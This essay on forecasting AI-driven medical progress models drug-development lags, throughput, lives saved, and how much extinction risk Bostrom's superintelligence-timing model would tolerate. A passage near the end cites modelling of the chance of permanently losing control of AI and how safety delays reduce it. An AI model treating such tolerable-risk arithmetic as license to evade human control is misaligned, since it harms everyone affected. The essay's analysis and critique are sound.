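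Older people would gain much less from slower ageing. A 70-year-old American has 16 years left on average, and a drug that halved the speed of ageing would add about five. A treatment that gave the same person the body of a 30-year-old would add 34 years. People who kept the 0.07% annual death rate of a 20-year-old would live for 1,400 years on average, the lifespan used in Bostrom's model.

### Evidence from animals

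Amodei gives reasons to think human lifespan can double. He writes that some drugs already increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years, so humans are not at an obvious upper limit. Bowhead whales, which are mammals, can also live for about 200 years. But turtles and whales evolved their long lifespans over millions of years, so they don't show what a drug can do for an adult human. A gain of 25% to 50% in humans would raise life expectancy from 79 to between 99 and 119, still far short of 150.

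The largest gains in lifespan have come in small, short-lived animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing a single gene can nearly double the lifespan of a worm. In a 2009 study, researchers started giving mice rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, at 20 months old, roughly equivalent to 60 years old in a person. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% for females and 9% for males. Two long American studies tested a restricted diet in rhesus monkeys, and only one found that the monkeys lived longer. If the effect keeps shrinking in longer-lived species, people may gain only a few years.

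Blagosklonny (2021) is more hopeful, arguing in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that drugs, diets and genetic changes that slow ageing in animals extend maximum lifespan by delaying many diseases at once. Doctors have so far treated people's diseases one at a time, which would explain why the average human lifespan has risen but the maximum has not. Peter Fedichev, a physicist who studies ageing, accepts that existing techniques could extend life somewhat, but argues in *Playing the Long Game Towards Radical Life Extension* that radical extension needs entirely new approaches.

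### Cellular reprogramming

The most promising new approach is cellular reprogramming. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for work that included using four genes to return adult cells to an embryo-like state. A cell that goes all the way back loses its identity as a nerve cell or a skin cell, and it can form a tumour. A Harvard team led by David Sinclair therefore left out one of the genes, which can cause cancer, and tried to turn cells back only part of the way. In 2020 the team reported that, in mice, the treatment doubled the number of surviving nerve cells in the eye, increased nerve regrowth fivefold and restored sight.

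Another group later gave the same three genes to mice that were already 124 weeks old. The treated mice lived about 18 more weeks, compared with 9 for the others. Their remaining life doubled, but their total lifespan rose by only about 7%.

In June 2026, Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, treated the first person (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). The patient had glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. According to Huxiu's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), doctors inject a harmless virus carrying the three genes into the eye, and the antibiotic doxycycline switches the genes on. They should turn off when the patient stops taking the drug. The company planned to begin with six glaucoma patients.

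By October, three people had received the therapy. It appeared safe, and two of them showed early signs of better vision (Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). Doctors can't normally restore sight lost to glaucoma, so a confirmed improvement would be important. But three patients are too few to confirm one, especially since vision test scores vary from day to day.

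Treating the whole body would be much harder. The company chose the eye partly because doctors can monitor it easily and little of the drug spreads elsewhere. Critics fear that the genes may stay slightly active even when the switch is off, and cause tumours. The body has roughly three trillion cells with a nucleus, so if one in a billion went all the way back to the embryonic state, about 3,000 cells would do so. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing at the University of Washington, sees enormous potential if the technique proves safe, but thinks catastrophic side effects are quite likely at this early stage. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a specialist in cancer cells, doubts that reprogramming will let people live as long as they like.

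Life Biosciences says it is treating one disease at a time and sees whole-body rejuvenation as a distant goal. Even if AI helped design a safe whole-body treatment soon, researchers could need years of further trials to learn whether it extended life.

### What the trend in life expectancy shows

Amodei also points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century. He thinks scientists would probably find a way to continue the trend by slowing ageing, because smooth trends are often the sum of very different advances.

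Most of the earlier rise cannot happen again, however, because it came from saving the young. In the 2024 table, only 656 of 100,000 Americans die before age five. Saving all of them would add about half a year to life expectancy. If nobody died before 65, life expectancy would rise to 84.7, only 5.7 years more than now.

S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) argued in 1990 that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of about 85. His 2024 paper with colleagues, *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*, covers the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only 6.5 years since 1990, despite rapid medical advances, according to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Olshansky concludes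 that curing diseases now adds less and less life, and that ageing itself is the main obstacle.

Forecasts for people already alive also suggest that gains in life expectancy are slowing. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* finds that, for people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading countries rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. For later generations, the gain is forecast to be 37% to 52% lower, depending on the forecasting method. Even if death rates fell twice as much as expected, the gain would be only 0.32 years per year of birth.

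Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, found a more hopeful pattern in 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 10% of regions with the lowest life expectancy, men gained 129 days of life expectancy a year in the 1990s but only 59 in the 2010s. In the 10% with the highest, the gain fell only from 90 days to 77. If life expectancy were near a fixed ceiling, the leading regions should have slowed most. The slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, many of which doctors already know how to prevent. Bonnet and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by three months a year for 160 years.

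Neither pace is close to what Amodei's prediction requires. Olshansky's figure is a gain of about 0.22 years of life expectancy per year, so 50 to 100 years at that pace would add 11 to 22 years. The historical pace of three months a year would add 12.5 to 25. A compressed century that continued either trend would raise American life expectancy to between 90 and 104.

But past trends cannot rule out a treatment for ageing, because nobody has yet received one. Olshansky accepts this, calling the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and wants more research on slowing ageing. Medicine has let far more people reach old age but has not yet clearly slowed ageing in anyone. William Mair, a Harvard biologist who also favours ambitious research, pointed out that maximum lifespan did not change during the study period (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching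 upper limits—for now* (2024)). The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122.

### Escape velocity

Some optimists think the first treatments for ageing need only add enough years for people to survive until better ones arrive. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) argues that even a modest success could lead to much larger ones. Amodei suggests that a lifespan of 150 might let most people now alive reach this "escape velocity", though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

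Under the Gompertz pattern, an adult's risk of death rises by about 9% with each year of age, so medicine would have to cut death rates by about 8% every year just to keep that person's risk from rising. The world's age-adjusted death rate fell by about 1.6% a year between 2000 and 2023, so progress would have to be about five times as fast. A tenfold speedup would exceed that pace for the 5 to 10 years of the compressed century, but escape velocity would require the pace to continue indefinitely.

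### Saving a child and saving a 90-year-old

Saving a five-year-old and saving a 90-year-old each count as one life saved, but they add very different numbers of years. At 2024 American death rates, a five-year-old has 74.5 years left on average, a 65-year-old 19.7 and a 90-year-old 4.6. Preventing a million deaths at five would add about 16 times as many years as preventing a million at 90. The real difference is probably larger, because a 90-year-old saved from death is likely to be sicker than others of the same age.

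Preventing a death in a poor country also adds fewer years of life than American figures suggest, though still many. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* estimates life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa at 66.1 years for women and 62.2 for men. A programme that saved 600,000 newborns there each year, about as many people as malaria kills, would add roughly 38 million years of life. A cure for ischaemic heart disease would prevent 16 times as many deaths, 9.5 million a year, but at 13 years each it would add only about three times as many years, or about 124 million.

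The 13-year estimate comes from American data. Heart disease kills people younger in many poorer countries, so the worldwide average may be higher. But it is probably below the GBD study's 25 years per death for noncommunicable diseases and injuries, a figure that overstates the benefit of curing diseases of old age.

A later treatment for ageing could greatly extend any of these lives, but only if the person survived until it became available. At 2024 death rates, 83% of 65-year-olds live another ten years, compared with 8% of 90-year-olds.

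## Combining the stages into one speedup figure

The speedup for the whole path from laboratory to pharmacy depends on how many years each stage took to begin with. If AI makes laboratory discovery ten times as fast, and clinical trials and regulatory review twice as fast, the whole path would be about 2.8 times as fast for a typical drug. Multiplying the three numbers gives 40x and averaging them gives 4.7x, but neither method takes the length of each stage into account.

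### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before, and soon accounts for most of the running time. If a fraction p of the original time goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, Amdahl's law gives:

Overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

The overall speedup stays below 1 ÷ (1 − p), however large s becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a project in which producing a design takes 20% of the time. An AI that did this 20 times as fast would speed up the whole project only 1.235x, and an infinitely fast one 1.25x. Hebenstreit and colleagues' formula for laboratory projects is the same law, with incompressible time as the part that doesn't change.

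*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the law to several stages with different speedups:

Overall speedup = 1 ÷ (w1 ÷ s1 + w2 ÷ s2 + …)

Each w is a stage's share of the original time, and each s is that stage's speedup. In practice, adding up the years is easier. The table does this for an illustrative drug that takes 13.5 years, within OpenAI's range of 12 to 15 years.

| What AI changes | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total | Speedup |
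|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 7.5 years | 1 year | 13.5 years | 1x |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 9 | 1.5x |
| Trials and review also twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 2.8x |
| Trials and review take one year in total | 0.5 | 1 for both | | 1.5 | 9x |

If discovery took no time, the drug would still take 8.5 years, a speedup of 1.6x. The exact speedup of discovery therefore matters little while trials stay slow. Hebenstreit and colleagues' formula gives 3.6x to 5.6x for a long laboratory project, and using those figures instead of 10x would only raise the total from 9 years to between 9.4 and 9.9. A forecaster with limited time would do better to spend most of it estimating how long trials will take.

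The last row is roughly Amodei's one-year drug with six months of discovery added. So far, only the COVID vaccines have got through trials and review that quickly.

Amdahl's law assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends, but *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that real work is seldom so orderly. The makers of the COVID vaccines overlapped stages, which shortens the path even if no stage gets faster. If overlapping the trial phases saved a year, the 4.75-year path would take 3.75 years, for an overall speedup of 3.6x.

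### From lag to effective speedup

The 13.5-year example covers the lag for a single drug, but AI could also work on many more drugs at once. Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law in computer science, describes this kind of gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which people can use to tackle more problems in the same time instead of solving one problem faster. Amodei expects AI to speed up work on individual problems and also increase the number being worked on at once.

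The effective speedup combines the two. It is the number of years of ordinary medical progress that reach patients within a period, divided by the length of that period. Let L be the new lag, S the speedup of throughput and H the length of the period, starting when the AI becomes available. For the first L years, patients receive only ordinary progress, from projects that began before the AI. For the rest of the period, they receive S times as much each year:

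Effective speedup = [min(L, H) + S × max(H − L, 0)] ÷ H

The first term is the lag or the period, whichever is shorter. The second counts the years left after the lag, or zero if there are none. Over ten years, with a lag of 4.75 years and ten times the usual throughput, patients would receive 4.75 years of ordinary progress and then 5.25 years at ten times the pace. That is 57.25 years of progress in total, or a speedup of 5.7x.

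The next table keeps throughput at 10x and uses the three lags from the first table. The last two columns add ten years of uptake, because a drug that few people can get does little for the death rate.

| Lag to approval | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 10 years, with slow uptake | Over 20 years, with slow uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 1.9x | 6.0x | 1.0x | 1.5x |
| 4.75 years | 5.7x | 7.9x | 1.0x | 3.4x |
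| 1.5 years | 8.7x | 9.3x | 1.0x | 4.8x |

If AI makes medical research ten times as productive, patients could therefore see 19 years of progress in the first decade or 87, depending on the lag. To deliver 100 years of progress in ten, throughput would have to rise about 12-fold with a lag of 1.5 years, 18-fold with a lag of 4.75 years and 91-fold with a lag of 9 years.

Amodei also allows for "a few tries" before a treatment works. If researchers needed three attempts of 1.5 years each, and had to learn from each before starting the next, the lag would be 4.5 years. The effective speedup over ten years would fall from 8.7x to 6x.

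This formula is rough arithmetic, and nobody has tested it against data. It leaves out the drugs that older projects keep delivering after the faster ones begin to arrive. Counting them would add between 0.1x and 0.9x to the ten-year figures, and AI could add more by speeding up drugs already in trials. But the formula also overstates the speedup by assuming that throughput jumps to its new level on the first day, when laboratories and trial sites take years to build. It also assumes that every year of progress is equally valuable and equally hard to achieve.

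The tenfold throughput is also an assumption, and a generous one. Lags add up across the stages, but throughput depends on the stage with the least capacity. If laboratories produced ten times as many candidates but hospitals could run only twice as many trials, the number of new treatments would only double. If AI also doubled the success rate, it would quadruple. With a lag of 4.75 years, the effective speedup over ten years would then be 2.6x instead of 5.7x.

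For now, the drug industry expects far less than a 900% rise. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports survey data suggesting that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. The survey concerns the AI that companies can buy today rather than powerful AI.

### Weak links

Economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the more general term "weak links" for scarce inputs that limit output. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a rubber seal failed, regardless of how good its other parts were.

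A standard formula for this is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two equally important inputs, it is:

Output = (½ × Aᵖ + ½ × Bᵖ)^(1/ρ), where the exponent p on A and B is also ρ

Here A could be the amount of intelligence applied to medical research and B the number of experiments and trials. The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) describes how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and output is their ordinary average. When ρ is negative they are poor substitutes. At ρ = −1 the formula becomes:

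Output = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. Raising intelligence to 10 increases output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 increases output to 1.98. Even unlimited intelligence would only double output. Amdahl's law gives the same results for a project in which AI can speed up only the work that takes half the time.

The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Output with unlimited intelligence |
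|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4x |
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.5 | 4x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| 0 or above | No limit |

Forecasters who agree that experiments are a bottleneck can therefore still differ more than tenfold about how much that bottleneck matters. The best evidence on ρ comes from the economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that ρ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. But that study measured how researchers of different ability combine in a team, and intelligence and experiments might combine differently.

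Benjamin Jones also suggests a simple test for ρ. It is probably low if people have become vastly better at one important task but the field as a whole has hardly sped up. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. He thinks AlphaFold is a similar case, since it predicts protein structures extremely quickly but has not done much to speed up drug design as a whole.

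Researchers have a similar dispute about whether scarce computing power would prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that the bottleneck is decisive only if research labour and computing power are "gross complements", meaning that ρ in the CES formula is below zero. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds the bottleneck objection unconvincing. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about medicine, because programmers can often get an answer sooner by running a smaller experiment, while a doctor can't make a patient's disease progress faster.

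### How many tasks AI takes over

In the CES example, the number of experiments stays fixed. Benjamin Jones's own model is more favourable to AI, because a laboratory that saves money on thinking can spend it on whatever is still scarce. He assumes that machines of all kinds take up a third of research spending and that ρ is −1. His results are upper limits, since they assume that the machines become infinitely good at their tasks:

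| What becomes infinitely productive | Maximum increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 1.44x |
| All of the tasks machines do now | 2.25x |
| Those tasks and 25% of the tasks people do now | 4x |
| Those tasks and 90% of the tasks people do now | 225x |

Having AI take over more tasks matters much more than having it get better at the ones it already does. A tenfold increase would require AI to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now. The powerful AI that Amodei describes would take over nearly all of them, so a tenfold increase is possible in this model. It would not be possible if more than half of those tasks needed human hands or human volunteers.

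However, the model measures progress per dollar, which is closer to throughput than to lag. Money saved on data analysis can pay for more nurses and mice, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up. Jones also expects the initial speedup to be larger than the lasting one in fields where discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates.

Economic history fits the idea that spreading automation to new tasks matters most. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. This preliminary estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses automated in which years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that desktop computers give people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100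 million times as productive.

### If AI redesigned the process

All these calculations assume that the process itself doesn't change. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the part that speeds up and the part that doesn't, but *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) describes this assumption as out of date even for computers.

Optimists can object that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way to skip some steps as well as speed up the others. Amodei suggests, for example, that AI could make human trials less necessary or help set up new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

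The 13.5-year example shows how much each kind of redesign could achieve. The table starts from the nine-year path, in which discovery is already ten times as fast, and shortens one part at a time to a quarter of its length. It divides the 7.5 years of trials into 47 months of recruitment, 26 of follow-up and 17 of gaps.

| Redesign | Part it shortens | New total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations replace most laboratory experiments | Discovery | 8.6 years | 1.6x |
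| Hospitals enrol patients as part of ordinary care | Recruitment | 6.1 years | 2.2x |
| Drugs work much better, or regulators accept earlier signs of benefit | Follow-up | 7.4 years | 1.8x |
| One continuous trial replaces the three phases | Gaps | 7.9 years | 1.7x |
| Regulators check the data as they arrive | Review | 8.3 years | 1.6x |
| All five | Everything | 2.25 years | 6x |

The objection is a good one, because the five changes together would raise the speedup from 1.5x to 6x. With ten times the throughput, the effective speedup over the first decade would be 8x. But no single change would raise the speedup much above 2x, so the optimistic case depends on most of them happening. AI could do much of the work on simulations and better drugs by itself. The other changes require hospitals, companies and regulators to agree to work differently, and Teslo argues that a lack of intelligence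 is rarely the main obstacle there.

If governments needed five years to agree on the redesigned system, the first drugs to go through all of it would arrive after 7.25 years.

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that AI could skip human trials by studying existing medical records. Records show which patients did well, but not whether a treatment was the reason. For example, doctors may have given a drug mostly to patients who were healthier to begin with.

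### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to quote the speedup of one task as if it applied to the whole path. When Claude designed protein binders, it may have done two months of work about 30 times as fast. But two months is only about 1% of the 13.5-year path, so even if everything else went perfectly, patients would get the drug only 1.01 times as fast. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn against this mistake and against treating a machine that handles many samples at once as if it finished each one sooner.

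Forecasters can also easily count the same gain twice. Throughput here means finished treatments, so a tenfold increase already includes any improvement in success rates. A forecaster who expects ten times as many approvals because AI will choose better drugs can't multiply again by two or three because fewer drugs will fail. Amodei's one-year timeline for a drug already assumes a large benefit to patients, so that benefit doesn't justify shortening the timeline further.

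A single best guess can mislead even when it is an accurate average. Suppose a forecaster thinks the lag, including uptake, is equally likely to be 4 years or 16. The average is 10 years, and putting that into the formula for a ten-year period with tenfold throughput gives 1.0x, or no benefit. But a 4-year lag would give 6.4x and a 16-year lag 1.0x, so the average result is 3.7x. Forecasters should calculate the result for each possible lag and then average the results.

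They should also ask whether the same thing could delay several stages at once. A shortage of nurses, for example, would slow both trials and the delivery of new treatments. If each of four stages has a 50% chance of going quickly and the four are independent, the chance that all of them go quickly is about 6%. If all four depend only on whether governments treat disease as an emergency, as they did with COVID, there is a 50% chance that all of them go quickly and a 50% chance that none do.

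## Turning the speedup into lives saved and tolerable risk

With a lag of 4.75 years and tenfold throughput, patients would receive about 57 years' worth of ordinary medical progress, instead of ten, in a decade. To estimate the lives saved, a forecaster needs to know how much one year of ordinary medical progress lowers the death rate.

### How much new medicine lowers death rates

The world's age-adjusted death rate fell by about 1.5% a year between 1950 and 2023 (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates*). New medicine accounts for only part of that fall.

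Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020), in *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care*, tried to separate the sources of the 3.3-year rise in US life expectancy between 1990 and 2015. They used disease models and other published research to divide up the effects of the twelve causes of death that had changed life expectancy most. They credited 44% of the total gain to public health, 35% to drugs and 13% to other medical care. The split varied greatly by disease. Drugs accounted for 52% of the fall in deaths from ischaemic heart disease, but chemotherapy accounted for only 5% of the fall in lung cancer deaths, most of which came from less smoking.

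Drugs therefore added about 1.2 years of life over 25 years. Halving death rates adds eight years of life under the Gompertz rule, so this gain is equivalent to death rates falling by about 0.4% a year. Including other medical care raises that rate to 0.55%.

The economist Frank Lichtenberg gets higher figures by testing whether life expectancy rose more in countries that took up newer drugs. NBER's *The Effect of New Drugs on Longevity* reports his estimate that new drugs added 0.8 years across 52 countries between 1986 and 2000, or about 0.5% a year by the same rule. His *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Longevity Growth in 30 Developing and High-income Countries, 2000-2009* found a gain of 1.27 years, or 1.2% a year. He credits newer drugs with 73% of the total rise in life expectancy, twice the share that Buxbaum and colleagues found for all drugs in the United States.

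Lichtenberg adjusts for income, schooling, health spending and several other differences. But a country that adopts new drugs quickly may also be improving its hospitals in ways these adjustments miss, and his method would then attribute the benefits of better hospitals to new drugs. Buxbaum and colleagues' figure could also overstate the effect of new drugs, because it includes wider use of old ones. Therefore, 0.5% a year is easier to defend than 1%, which is better treated as an optimistic case.

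### Lives saved in ten years

Suppose that 62 million people a year would die without the AI, that new medicine normally lowers death rates by 1% a year, and that AI raises throughput tenfold. After a lag of L years, patients begin to receive ten years of progress every year, nine more than they would have had anyway. From then on:

Deaths averted in year t = 62 million × [1 − 0.99^(9 × (t − L))]

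With a lag of 4.75 years, patients have had 5.25 years of faster progress by the end of the decade, which gives them about 47 extra years' worth of progress. Each extra year of progress multiplies the death rate by 0.99, so 47 of them multiply it by 0.62. The death rate is then 38% lower than it would have been, and by then the AI is preventing 23 million deaths a year. Over the whole decade, it prevents 66 million.

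| Lag | Cut in death rate after ten years, at 1% | Lives saved, at 1% | Lives saved, at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 9% | 3 million | 1.4 million |
| 4.75 years | 38% | 66 million | 36 million |
| 1.5 years | 54% | 159 million | 89 million |

Halving the annual improvement roughly halves the number of lives saved, while shortening the lag from 9 years to 1.5 multiplies that number by more than 50. The 9 in the formula is the throughput speedup minus one, so fourfold throughput changes it to 3. With the 4.75-year lag, the totals then fall to 24 million and 13 million.

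These lags end at approval. By this formula, if each treatment took another ten years to come into wide use, the AI would save nobody within the decade and would reach the same totals ten years later.

The table's totals are also somewhat too high, because some of the people saved will die of something else before the decade ends. If they died at 6% a year, the rate for Americans in their early eighties, the 159 million would fall to about 134 million.

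By the same arithmetic, with a 4.75-year lag, getting the AI one year later would mean about 22 million more deaths within the decade, or 59,000 for each day of delay. At 0.5% a year, the daily figure would be 33,000. People who say that each day of delay means 170,000 more deaths assume that AI would end all death on the day it arrived.

A 1% chance that everyone dies means 83 million deaths on average. Judged only by deaths within ten years, saving 66 million lives would justify an extinction risk of up to 0.8%, and saving 159 million would justify up to 1.9%. But this comparison ignores everything after the tenth year, when people could keep benefiting from the new medicine. Bostrom's model counts those later years.

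### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years of life without it, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, everyone gets a longer life expectancy. Launching raises the average number of years left as long as the risk is below this level:

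Tolerable risk = 1 − 40 ÷ (life expectancy after AI)

Bostrom's main case is a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which gives a tolerable risk of 97%. He also considers a gain of only 20 years, for the case where ageing remains untreated. The tolerable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. With a gain of three years, it is 7%.

A risk of 97% would be justified only if AI ended ageing. Faster progress of the usual kind would achieve something closer to the smaller gains. In the 4.75-year case above, the lower death rates at the end of the decade would add 2.7 years to life expectancy if new medicine normally lowers death rates by 0.5% a year, or 5.5 years if it lowers them by 1%. The tolerable risk would be 6% to 12%. Even if AI fitted 100 years of progress into ten, the gain would be about 5 to 10 years and the tolerable risk 12% to 21%.

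Bostrom also considers that life after AI might be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the tolerable risk would rise from 33% to 67% for the 20-year gain, and from 7% to 53% for the three-year gain. Most of the case for taking the risk would then rest on the better quality of life, so someone arguing from medicine would have to explain how much of that improvement comes from medicine.

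Other adjustments lower the figures. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, a rate Bostrom uses in later models, the tolerable risks fall from 97%, 33% and 7% to 44%, 15% and 3%. He also points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, though it is an even bet in his basic model. To allow for this caution, he uses a standard formula in which each extra year is worth a little less than the last. With a parameter he takes from health economics, a person would accept only about a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life.

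### Adding the lag to Bostrom's model

Bostrom does not expect AI just short of superintelligence to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then take time to reach patients worldwide. Yet in his models, death rates drop as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. Superintelligence might shorten these delays, but it would still need factories and, for many treatments, data on patient outcomes.

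The model can include a lag of L years before the new medicine arrives. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year during the lag, so the share still alive at the end is e^(−L/40), where e is about 2.718. For a 20-year lag, that share is 61%. People live an average of 15.7 years during the lag, and the 61% who survive it then get the longer life expectancy. If that is 60 years, total life expectancy is 15.7 + 0.61 × 60, or about 52 years, and the tolerable risk is 1 − 40/52, or 23%.

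| Life expectancy once treatments arrive | No lag | 4.75-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| 60 years | 33% | 31% | 23% |
| 43 years | 7% | 6% | 4% |

The lag makes little difference if AI ends ageing, because even a 61% chance of living for 1,400 years is worth far more than 40 years. If the gain is modest, a 20-year lag cuts the maximum tolerable risk in the model by roughly 30% to 40%.

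A lag before treatments arrive can greatly change how much risk older people could accept. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. If a treatment that added three years to anyone's life were available immediately, a 90-year-old American with 4.6 years left could accept a 39% risk to get it, compared with 13% for a 65-year-old. If the treatment took ten years to arrive, only 8% of 90-year-olds would live to receive it, and their tolerable risk would fall to 5%, compared with 11% for 65-year-olds.

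The assumption that one person in 40 dies each year also makes waiting look deadlier than it is. It implies 207 million deaths a year among 8.3 billion people. INED's *All countries* gives a world death rate of 7.7 per 1,000 people for 2026, or about 64 million deaths. Bostrom chose the constant rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but deaths are actually concentrated in old age. A 20-year lag would therefore do the average person less harm than the table shows.

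### Waiting for safer AI

Few people who want to slow AI down want to stop it forever, so the choice is usually between launching now and launching later. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence too early against other threats it could protect people from, such as bioweapons. Bostrom uses the same kind of trade-off, with ordinary deaths as the harm from waiting. He assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, so the best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save enough lives to make up for that year's deaths.

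Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. If success means living for 1,400 years, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is 32%. If success means living for 60 years, the best wait is 30 years and the risk at launch is 11%. If it means living for 43 years, the best wait is 60 years and the risk at launch is 2%. In that last case, more than three-quarters of the people now alive would die before the launch, but they would lose only about three years each by missing it.

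Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually short therefore depends on AI ending ageing and on his high death rate. With the actual rate of 7.7 per 1,000, the best wait in the 1,400-year case would be about 28 years instead of nine. The true answer is between the two, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

Safety research may also progress unevenly. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes it would go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they could study that system directly. He often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

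In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how much a short delay could lower the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. In a scenario based on a forecasting group's judgements, that chance is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. A developer that did safety research first, and delayed no stage of development by more than a year, could cut it to 8%. Gan stresses that the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

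A much smaller reduction than that would justify a delay. A one-year delay that leads to 22 million more deaths, as in the 4.75-year case, still saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Even if AI would have prevented every death that year, the reduction would need to be only about 0.8 points.

### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom defends his simple models as a way to see the structure of the problem, but says they do not by themselves support any particular policy. He says he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

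The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this defence in *Full speed ahead!*, calling it a "motte-and-bailey tactic", meaning that Bostrom can retreat to a modest claim when challenged while readers remember a bolder one. Bostrom's paper gives this complaint some support, because he warns against drawing policy from the models but then offers a "possible practical upshot", which is to move quickly towards advanced AI and be ready to slow down near the end.

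Häggström also argues that most people care about more than their own remaining years. If someone offered them a chance to live to 1,000 in return for a risk of being killed by AI in 2030, he thinks they would reject even a 1% risk as absurd. Many also care whether humanity continues after them. The model can include this by adding a value V, measured in years of a person's own life, that people place on humanity's survival:

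Tolerable risk = (life expectancy after AI − 40) ÷ (life expectancy after AI + V)

If people value humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own lives, the tolerable risk falls from 33% to 20% for the 20-year gain, from 7% to 4% for the three-year gain, and only from 97% to 94% if AI ends ageing. If they value it as much as 400 more years, the tolerable risk is 4% for the 20-year gain, 0.7% for the three-year gain, and 76% if AI ends ageing.

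Some critics have focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also represent the share of people who die. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than a trade in which 97% of people certainly die and the rest get very long lives. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, and the 97% chance that everyone dies may be worse, since it would probably leave no one to rebuild. Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery differs morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the simplest model leaves out how gains and losses are shared.

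Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Better estimates of medical progress cannot answer this objection, because people may refuse a risk even when the odds have been estimated correctly, just as a patient may refuse an operation.

### What to subtract

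The lives-saved formula leaves out ordinary progress, so it counts nine extra years of progress for each year instead of ten. Including ordinary progress can make a small benefit look large. At 1% a year, ordinary new medicine would prevent about 30 million deaths over ten years compared with today's death rates. With a nine-year lag, a forecaster who compared the AI future with today's death rates would credit AI with saving about 33 million lives instead of 3 million.

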